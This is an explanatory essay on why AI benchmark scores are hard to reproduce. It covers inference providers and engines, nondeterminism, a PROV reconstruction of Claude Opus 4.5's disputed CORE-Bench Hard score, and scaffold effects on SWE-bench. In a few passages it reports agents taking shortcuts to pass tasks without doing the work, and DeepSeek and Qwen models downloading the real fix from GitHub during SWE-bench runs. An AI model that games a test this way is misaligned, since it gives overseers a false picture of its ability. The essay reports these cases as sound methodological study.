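Companies that sell access to closed models do not always reveal token probabilities. Evaluators now usually let the model write out its answer and have software search the text for a letter, which means a correct answer can be marked wrong if the software can't find the letter. On GPQA-Diamond, random guessing would score 25%, but Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI because it often ignored the required answer format. Epoch AI publishes the transcripts of its GPQA-Diamond runs, so a reader can check whether a model got the science wrong or only the format. It has kept its MATH Level 5 transcripts offline because of a copyright discussion, and for FrontierMath it publishes only those for ten public questions.

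A discrepancy similar to the LLaMA one remains unexplained. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed, but says the exact source of such gaps is hard to find because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Hugging Face could explain the LLaMA discrepancy because the code for all three implementations was public.

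Newer models seem less sensitive to the prompt, at least on simple tests. The four libraries that Epoch AI compared on GPQA-Diamond differ from one another at least as much as the MMLU implementations did, but varying the prompt and temperature changed gpt-oss's score by no more than chance could explain. Epoch AI also says that developers' reported scores on this benchmark match independent runs.

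However, a test with 198 questions can detect only large effects. Two single passes scoring about 77% would have to differ by roughly 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI's result makes a gap as wide as LLaMA's very unlikely for gpt-oss, but the choice of prompt could still change the score by a few points.

### Providers and inference engines

For open models, Epoch AI found that the company serving the model affected the score more than the prompt did. Besides cutting answers short or returning empty ones, several providers rejected requests because Epoch AI had exceeded a rate limit. In this experiment, which averaged four runs per provider, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. (It doesn't usually do this for the scores it publishes.)

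Some of the difference between providers therefore came from rejected requests rather than worse answers. Suppose a model answers 140 of 198 questions correctly and 20 requests fail. Its score is 71% if the failures count as wrong and 79% if they are excluded. A reader can calculate both figures if the evaluator records failures separately. The higher figure overstates the model's accuracy if the failures fall on the hardest questions, as those caused by timeouts and token limits probably do. For instance, gpt-oss 120B needed more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, and Epoch AI dropped the providers that allowed fewer.

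Scores also depend on the test date and the type of API. Providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and serving bugs tend to disappear over time. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard Chat Completions format.

Outsiders can rarely see what goes wrong inside a provider, but they can study the same kind of software on their own machines. An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and computes its output. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models in five engines and a reference library, using the same prompts, the same hardware and a temperature of zero. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics word problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% in the reference library and 61.9%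 in the Ollama engine.

Much of that gap came from two defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to the prompt even when the researchers used the option for sending text unaltered, and it applied a penalty for repeating tokens. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Those gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap. If an evaluator had logged the prompt before sending it, the log would have lacked the marker that the model received.

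With the defaults corrected, small differences in the engines' arithmetic still raised some scores and lowered others. The ranking of the five models matched the reference library's in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the exception, two models swapped places on GPQA-Diamond, ending up one question apart. The choice of engine is therefore a serious problem when comparing two close scores but a minor one when telling a strong model from a weak one.

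Researchers often leave the engine out of their papers. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 in which researchers ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 without shared code, 36% named the engine.

They recommend different records for different kinds of access. People who run a model themselves should report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the numerical precision, the hardware and any optimizations. Customers of a hosted service can't see most of that, so they should report the provider, the model identifier, the date, every API setting and any system fingerprint the service returns. If a router such as OpenRouter passes requests on, the evaluator should also record which provider answered each one.

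### Why the same settings can give different answers

Two runs of a model at temperature zero with the same settings often produce different text, even though the model always picks its most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and every later token depends on the one the model picks.

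Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the change in order between runs to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. A busy server forms larger batches, and the batch size affects how the processor divides up its sums, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. A common theory is that the order changes because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab points out that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor, gives exactly the same result each time.

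To measure the effect, the lab sent a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

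Wording can differ without changing the score. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model 3,380 questions from five benchmarks at temperature zero and compared repeated runs.

| Change between runs | Texts that differed | Marks that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the software | 24.6% | 1.4% |
| Sending the same questions in another order | 29.0% | 1.7% |
| Either change, with batch-invariant routines | 0% | 0% |

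Overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 86% because about as many answers became correct as became incorrect. In this setup, the batch-invariant routines slowed the model by only about 4%.

When Rane stored the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, 3.9% of marks changed even with batch-invariant routines. With the ordinary routines, 63 answers changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong compared with one of the reference runs, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the precision made no difference.

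An outsider who reruns a benchmark of this size and finds 50 changed marks has not necessarily found a mistake. Pairs of Rane's three restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions. One repeat isn't enough to establish the normal amount of variation, and Rane recommends at least three runs.

Short tests with long answers are much less stable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, AIME, under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. At temperature zero, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 points, or nearly three problems, in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The accuracy did not vary in 32-bit arithmetic, but that format takes twice the memory and time. Averaging over many runs also helps. When Yuan and colleagues raised the temperature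 to 0.7 and averaged 64 BF16 runs in each of six setups, the standard deviation between setups was 0.4 points.

Customers of a hosted model can't choose its arithmetic and may not notice when it changes. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70 prompts five times a day for two days. Every prompt got the same label all five times within a day. From one day to the next, one label changed on one of Google's two services and two changed on the other, although the model identifier stayed the same.

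*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the model and tokenizer revisions, engine, precision, cache state and batch policy for an exact replay. An evaluator of a hosted model could supply few of these, and the batches also contain other customers' requests. The same work advises most evaluators to compare outcomes on matched tasks instead of demanding identical text. A reader needs the mark on every question from several runs to make that comparison, and an evaluator can publish those marks without the provider's help.

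## CORE-Bench Hard: one disputed score written out as a PROV record

A task in CORE-Bench Hard takes an AI agent dozens of steps, while a language model can answer an MMLU question in one. The agent receives the code, data and README file of a published paper. It has to install the right software, find and run the right command, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a classifier is or what the label on an axis says.

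Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* from papers on CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code that others can run. They chose 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, checked that each paper's code ran on their own machines, and kept 45 papers for testing. At the easier levels, the agent also gets either the finished output or a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for building a working software environment. At the Hard level it gets neither, and the best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the tasks.

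Each paper is one task, and an agent passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. With 45 tasks, each pass is worth 2.22 points.

### HAL's standard scaffolds and traces

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the official leaderboard for CORE-Bench Hard. Kapoor and Stroebl built HAL partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Only two of its nine benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold.

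A scaffold connects to HAL through one function that takes in tasks and returns answers. HAL runs each task in a separate environment and enforces any time limit. A logging tool called Weave saves each model call with its parameters and labels the call by run and task.

HAL's standard scaffold for this benchmark is CORE-Agent, which has prompts and tools designed for reproducing papers. At least two programs have that name. Siegel and colleagues built the 2024 version on AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, while HAL's version uses Hugging Face's smolagents library.

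Anyone can download the saved logs, which HAL calls traces, and decrypt them with the script on the project's home page. HAL encrypts the traces so that automated scrapers don't collect the benchmark's answers, which could then end up in a model's training data.

### How 42% became 95%

HAL published its first results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, including the 42% with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the HAL team, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code and that the grader was marking some correct answers wrong. The team spent three days checking. According to HAL's *Insights* page, Kapoor (2025) announced the outcome on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The model scored 78% in Claude Code with automatic grading, and 95% after the team corrected the marks by hand.

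Most of the trouble came from how the grader handled numbers. Siegel and colleagues had run the code for each paper three times. The grader accepted a numerical answer if it fell within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ manual runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ is a constant that depends on $n$. For three runs $t$ is 4.30, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean.

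This interval is generous when results vary, but if all three runs give the same number, $s$ is zero and it shrinks to a single point. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. On any other numerical question, the grader could fail an agent for a tiny difference in floating-point arithmetic.

Rounding caused similar failures. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose correct value is 0.4929241 but whose plot legend reads 0.493. An exact match can accept only one of them. Some questions were also ambiguous. One asks for the colour of the line with the highest activation, but the output has two plots of that activation in different colours.

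The HAL team judged Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight tasks with faults like these. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. The code had run successfully when Siegel and colleagues built the benchmark, so keeping the task usable required a saved copy of the dataset as well as a record of its source.

Kapoor notes that such faults were much less apparent when the top score was around 20%. Agents then often got stuck installing software before they could produce a correct answer for the grader to wrongly reject.

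### The first run in PROV

The record below uses W3C's text notation, slightly simplified, with a dash for any unspecified item. `UNSTATED` marks a detail that HAL's public pages and papers do not give for this run. `LOGGED?` marks a detail that is also missing there but should be in the traces, since Weave saves the parameters of each call. The number of passes is calculated from the percentage.

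```
// What went in
entity(model-1, [label="Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)",
                 snapshot="LOGGED?"])
entity(tasks, [name="CORE-Bench Hard", count=45, commit="UNSTATED"])
entity(core-agent, [prov:type='prov:Plan', library="smolagents",
                    commit="UNSTATED"])
entity(settings-1, [reasoning="LOGGED?", temperature="LOGGED?",
                    image-model="LOGGED?", step-limit="UNSTATED",
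                    time-limit="UNSTATED", machine="UNSTATED"])

// The run
activity(run-1, -, -, [runs=1, cost="$168.99"])
used(run-1, model-1, -)
used(run-1, tasks, -)
used(run-1, settings-1, -)
wasAssociatedWith(run-1, hal-team, core-agent)
wasGeneratedBy(transcripts-1, run-1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(answers-1, run-1, -)

// The grading
entity(grader, [rule="95% prediction interval", commit="UNSTATED"])
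entity(answer-key, [source="three manual runs", software="UNSTATED"])
activity(grading-1, -, -)
used(grading-1, answers-1, -)
used(grading-1, answer-key, -)
used(grading-1, grader, -)
entity(score-1, [passed=19, total=45, percent=42.22])
wasGeneratedBy(score-1, grading-1, -)
```

The line with `wasAssociatedWith` states that the HAL team carried out the run with CORE-Agent as its plan.

The record includes the cost because the percentage alone doesn't identify the run. Four rows of HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, show 42.22%. Like the run recorded here, one of them is Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but it used high reasoning effort and cost $152.66, as *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* confirms. Kapoor's announcement compares Claude Code with "42%" without specifying which of these two runs got that score. The record describes the one without the "High" label.

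The model's label gives only a month, which doesn't identify the exact version. Kapoor and Stroebl had already encountered this kind of ambiguity when the hosting company Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1, on the day of its release, under the old version's endpoint name.

The field for an image model matters because the score may not depend on Opus 4.5 alone. The 2024 version of CORE-Agent sent figures to an OpenAI model, which returned a description. According to HAL's leaderboard, some agents use a secondary model such as GPT-4o to process images. If that happened in this run, the other model's misreadings could have caused some of the 26 failures.

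When Nadgir and colleagues ran CORE-Agent on a revised version of the benchmark in 2026, they gave it five hours per task, 200 steps and one retry. The same limits may have applied in November 2025, but using them to fill gaps in this record would present a guess as a fact.

The answer key also needs a provenance record. Nadgir and colleagues found a task whose answer changes if the agent uses Python 3.12 and newer libraries instead of Python 3.6, which the original runs used. At the Hard level the agent has to choose its own software, so it could do everything right and still get a number that differs from the key.

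Another task had given the same answer in all three manual runs, but two more runs showed that the answer varied. Three matching runs are weak evidence that a result is fixed. If a program gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, three runs will agree about half the time.

### The second run and the regrade

The Claude Code run and the correction by hand add new entities and activities and leave the earlier lines unchanged.

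```
// The second run
entity(model-2, [label="Claude Opus 4.5", snapshot="LOGGED?"])
entity(claude-code-setup, [prov:type='prov:Plan', file="main.py",
                           claude-code-version="UNSTATED"])
wasAttributedTo(claude-code-setup, carlini)
entity(settings-2, [reasoning="LOGGED?", temperature="LOGGED?",
                    step-limit="UNSTATED", time-limit="UNSTATED",
                    machine="UNSTATED"])
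activity(run-2, -, -, [runs=1, cost="$87.16"])
used(run-2, model-2, -)
used(run-2, tasks, -)
used(run-2, settings-2, -)
wasAssociatedWith(run-2, hal-team, claude-code-setup)
wasGeneratedBy(transcripts-2, run-2, -)
wasGeneratedBy(answers-2, run-2, -)

// Automatic grading
activity(grading-2, -, -)
used(grading-2, answers-2, -)
used(grading-2, answer-key, -)
used(grading-2, grader, -)
entity(score-2, [passed=35, total=45, percent=77.78])
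wasGeneratedBy(score-2, grading-2, -)

// Correction by hand
activity(regrade, -, -, [marked-correct=8, removed=1,
                         task-names="UNSTATED"])
used(regrade, answers-2, -)
used(regrade, score-2, -)
wasAssociatedWith(regrade, hal-team, -)
entity(score-3, [passed=42, total=44, percent=95.5])
wasGeneratedBy(score-3, regrade, -)
wasDerivedFrom(score-3, score-2, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
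```

The record has two model entities because HAL lists the second run under a different label, *Claude Opus 4.5*, with no month. They are probably the same version, and the identifiers in the two sets of traces should show whether they are. The record uses the same `tasks`, `answer-key` and `grader` entities for both runs, which amounts to a claim that none of them changed in between. The leaderboard implies this by ranking the runs together, but no commit hash confirms it.

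Kapoor writes that the HAL team ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the record links the team to the run and Carlini to the setup. Carlini had results before the team did. If those results came from a separate run, that run's score is not on the leaderboard, which counts only one run. HAL is a third party, but Anthropic makes both the model and Claude Code, so the 78% is a third-party score that depends on first-party software.

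In the regrade, the dash after `hal-team` means that no plan is specified. Kapoor doesn't mention any written rules for deciding which answers deserved a pass, and naming a plan would assert that the team had some. Anyone who publishes a record like this should put it in a bundle attributed to them, because HAL did not write the reconstruction.

### Rebuilding the 95%

The 78%, like the 42%, corresponds to a whole number of tasks, 35 of 45. The 95% does not follow from the published account.

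The Claude Code run failed ten tasks under automatic grading. If the team changed eight of those failures to passes and removed one of the tasks, one failure should remain, for a score of 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But Kapoor reports two remaining failures, which gives 42 out of 44, or 95.5%, the figure on the leaderboard.

The run may have already passed one of the eight tasks despite its faulty grading, or it may have passed the task that the team later removed, perhaps by finding the answer outside the missing dataset. Either explanation would give a total of 42 of 44. A third possibility is that the team left the removed task in the total, since 43 of 45 is 95.56%. But that would normally round to 95.6%, and it conflicts with Kapoor's description of the two failures, neither of which involves missing data.

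A list of the nine tasks with their original and revised marks would resolve the discrepancy. HAL's leaderboard has a heatmap of each agent's results by task, which should identify the ten automatic failures but not which ones the team overturned. The discrepancy is about two points, so it hardly affects the conclusion that Opus 4.5 can do most of these tasks, but it means an outsider can't reproduce the 95% from the published account.

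Undeserved passes could be a bigger problem than undeserved failures. Kapoor describes a manual check of answers the grader had rejected, which could only raise the score. Nadgir and colleagues later used a language model to search the logs of several strong agents for undeserved passes as well, and checked by hand what it flagged. They found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the answer from existing files with little or no work. In one task they examined, an agent could guess the label of a blue line from the plotting software's default colour order. In another, it could count rows in a data file without running the paper's analysis.

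They also found 15 tasks that no agent could solve or that had errors in the question, answer key or grading. Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so 31 of the original 45 had at least one problem. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make a 39-task version, CORE-Bench v1.1. They don't report how many of Opus 4.5's original 35 passes relied on shortcuts. Until someone counts them, the 95% is better evidence that the model can find the requested answers than that it can reproduce the papers.

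### What a reader can do with the record

A reader can compare the 42% with the 78% because the tasks and the automatic grader were apparently the same. The difference of 36 points, or 16 tasks, has a standard error of about 10 points if we treat the runs as independent samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with one run each. More runs would have helped, but Kapoor and Stroebl found them too expensive for most evaluations, and 47 of the 49 rows on the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard come from a single run.

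The 42% and the 95% shouldn't be compared directly, because the leaderboard gives a corrected score only for the Claude Code run. But a reader can use the record to work out how much the same corrections could have changed the first run's score. At best, the first run failed the removed task and was wrongly failed on all eight of the others, so its score would rise to 27 of 44, or 61%. At worst, it had passed the removed task and gained nothing on the other eight, so its score would fall to 18 of 44, or 41%. Those eight corrections therefore can't close the gap between the scaffolds. This calculation needs only the published counts, and it bounds the effect of the corrections more tightly than the leaderboard does.

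Rescoring would replace that range with a single number. An outsider could decrypt the first run's traces, extract the submitted answers and mark them under better rules, such as those Nadgir and colleagues have published. Their grader allows for small floating-point differences, accepts an unrounded result when the key has a rounded one, treats the word "True" and the programming value True as the same answer, and accepts several answers to some ambiguous questions. The rise from 78% to 95% shows that rescoring saved answers can change a score substantially, although the people who rescored them also ran the leaderboard.

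On CORE-Bench v1.1, Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code, a gap of only three tasks. Ten of the 39 tasks were new, so with CORE-Agent the model must have solved at least 22 of the 29 remaining old ones, compared with only 19 of all 45 in the first run. Removing bad tasks can't explain that increase by itself. Corrected questions, fairer grading, changes to CORE-Agent, different settings and luck are all possible causes. Outsiders therefore have a reason to regrade the first run's answers, which would show how much the grading contributed.

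The transcripts could reveal other causes. In three benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, Kapoor and Stroebl found that agents ran into an obstacle in their environment, such as a missing file or a crashed browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A reader could check how many of the first run's 26 failures fit that description. A reader can't attribute the 16-task difference to the scaffold from the record alone, because the reasoning budget and time limit may have differed too.

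An outsider rerunning the test would have HAL's public code and the `main.py` file that the leaderboard offers with its Claude Code entries, but the version of Claude Code is missing, which is a serious gap. When Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a similar tool, accuracy was about 40% higher in the older version. The newer one issued about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter of the output tokens. Someone who reran the Claude Code test today and got 60% wouldn't know whether the original score was wrong or the tool had changed.

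Even with a complete version of the first record, a reader could not have predicted the second result, because the record would list the scaffold that the team used but could not show how well the model would do in one that nobody had tried. The neighbouring results gave little reason to expect it either. High reasoning effort left the score at 42%, and HAL's general-purpose scaffold lowered it to 33%. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with CORE-Agent, which might have made a reader suspicious, but the difference was only four tasks.

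HAL's *Claude Code* page lists results for other models in Claude Code, but these would not have been a reliable guide either. The table uses the CORE-Agent scores from Kapoor's announcement, with the number of tasks solved in brackets.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% (15) | 47% (21) | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (20) | 62% (28) | +8 |
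| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% (23) | 42% (19) | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% (19) | 78% (35) | +16 |

Kapoor chose the better of each model's two CORE-Agent runs. The better run used high reasoning effort for both Sonnet models but not for Opus 4.1, which scored 42% in CORE-Agent with high effort, the same as in Claude Code. From the first three rows alone, a reader might have expected Opus 4.5 to lose four tasks or gain eight, but would have had no reason to expect a gain of sixteen.

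## Changing only the scaffold: what a record can and cannot explain

Switching Claude Opus 4.5 from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised its score on CORE-Bench Hard by 36 points, but the same switch lowered Opus 4.1's by 9. If scaffolds often matter that much, readers can learn little about the model from a score reported without its scaffold. Several groups have kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, most often on SWE-bench Verified.

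SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain that the model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The evaluation harness then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and a selection of tests that passed before, which should still pass. Three people reviewed each task for clarity and fairness, though Brand and Denain estimate that 5 to 10% are still faulty. The reviewers thought that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the bugs in under an hour. Nearly half of the bugs come from the web framework Django, and models have probably seen much of this public code in training.

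### Published gaps between scaffolds

Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Brand and Denain give older examples. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33% with Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for R1-0528 with Agentless, but the model scored only 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Some models often failed to call those tools correctly, so they could fail a task before reaching the bug. Neither article reports how much scores vary when the same run is repeated, so readers can't tell how much of each gap is noise.

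In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark. They used nearly the same instructions throughout and limited each attempt to 15 minutes.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen; MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000; 37,000 |
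| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000; 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000; 1,547,000 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points within each model, and the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18. Reported token use differs about 40-fold, which is far too much to be chance, but some of the difference may come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's total is about 13,000 tokens per task, or roughly 500 to 750 per turn, which seems too few to cover its instructions and a conversation that grows with every turn. Goose reports a single total, whereas the totals for the other two scaffolds add up prompts, responses and cached text. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes. A record that gave only "tokens used" would not show how each scaffold counted them.

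A smaller study used tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents, which comes with four scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in all four scaffolds on the same 15 tasks at temperature zero. GPT-4o's score varied the most, from 0.667 in the best scaffold to 0.400 in the worst, a difference of four tasks. When they reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold with nothing changed, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. None of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant.

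### Liu and Han's reruns

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares differences between scaffolds with differences between repeated runs of the same setup. (Like several other papers here, it calls the scaffold a harness.) Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They separated the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified from 447 others. They also cut off internet access after early runs in which the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

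The table gives the number of hard tasks solved, out of 45, for five of the models. Each number is one run.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |

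Averaged over all seven models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points on the hard tasks, and chance could explain all the differences. Four of the models also ran on the larger set, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In the median case, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did an identical rerun.

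Some pairings still stood out. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over two runs in each. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its responses hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue a response that was cut off. An outsider could find a cause like this in the transcripts, but probably not in a list of settings.

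Liu and Han also calculate how small a difference their test can detect. With 45 tasks, it would detect a real gap of a dozen points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point gap four times in five. Vats and Golev's 50 tasks are therefore too few to rule out moderately large effects, and the 15 tau-bench tasks can rule out very little.

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

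Statisticians describe results like these by splitting each score into four parts:

$$B_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $B_{ms}$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the scores. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_s$ is how far the scaffold's average does. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is how much better or worse the model scores in this scaffold than those two averages would predict. With repeated runs, one can also separate the interaction from noise.

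The two Opus models on CORE-Bench Hard make a simple example. The scores on HAL's pages *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* correspond to these numbers of solved tasks, out of 45:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | 27 |
| Scaffold's average | 21 | 27 | 24 |

Opus 4.5 averages 3 tasks above the overall average of 24, and so does Claude Code. If these effects simply added, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would solve 24 + 3 + 3 = 30 tasks. It solved 35, so the interaction is 5. In a two-by-two table, the interaction has the same size in every cell, and only its sign changes. Squaring the effects gives variances of 9 for the model, 9 for the scaffold and 25 for the interaction, so the interaction accounts for 58% of the variation, and the model and the scaffold for 21% each.

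The table therefore doesn't support attributing the 78% mainly to the model or mainly to the scaffold. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks than Opus 4.1 in Claude Code but 4 fewer in CORE-Agent. These gaps differ by 20 tasks, with a standard error of about 6 if the four runs are independent samples, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the exact shares depend on reasoning effort, which HAL's pages don't give for the Claude Code runs. Both models also have a CORE-Agent run with high reasoning effort, and each of those runs solved 19 tasks. Using them instead makes the three variances equal, at 16 each, and the interaction's share falls from 58% to a third. A reader would need to know the reasoning effort in the Claude Code runs to choose between the two calculations.

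### Why the studies disagree

The scaffolds in Liu and Han's test are finished products whose developers have spent a lot of time on the same kind of task. In other comparisons, the scaffolds differ much more. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, HAL found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, which is built for fixing bugs, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap and another of nearly 48 points for o4-mini.

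In extreme cases, a scaffold can do nearly all the work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark that some of them had helped create. Its standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models from three providers submitted byte-for-byte identical files in this scaffold, and a script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for the best models. When the researchers left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the models and compared the data with the correct answers, scores on the same task ranged from 0 to 1. A record of the standard runs would need to list the decisions the scaffold made, because the model's name on the leaderboard gave no useful information.

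The range of models matters too. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree between two scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

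CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement even though Opus 4.5 nearly doubled its score there. This is possible because the estimate covers 34 models, including many weak ones that do badly in any scaffold, and HAL ran only four of its models in Claude Code. A benchmark can rank strong and weak models reliably and still mislead a reader who wants to compare two strong ones.

Developers may also train a model to work with a particular scaffold. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Kapoor also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, so tuning is a possible explanation. In their own runs, though, Opus 5.5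 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other scaffolds on the larger set, and no higher on the hard tasks. A provenance record could settle whether tuning was responsible only if it covered the model's training as well as the evaluation.

### One scaffold name, many configurations

A scaffold's name identifies it about as loosely as a product name identifies a model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of the same scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One sent the model the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72, a gain of 17 percentage points with the same model and scaffold name. The limit was much tighter than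 current models usually face, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

The adapter that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A reader who saw only the scaffold's name might have blamed the scaffold for a fault in the adapter.

Readers also can't always tell from a scaffold's name whether it gives the model unfair help. One of the scaffolds that come with tau-bench shows the model worked examples before each task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues note that HAL excluded this scaffold because the examples overlapped with the benchmark's test tasks.

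Popular scaffolds get more than two new releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. Most releases may not affect the score. In the same research, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement, though token use nearly doubled. But an outsider can't know in advance which releases will affect the score, so the record needs to include the scaffold's version number.

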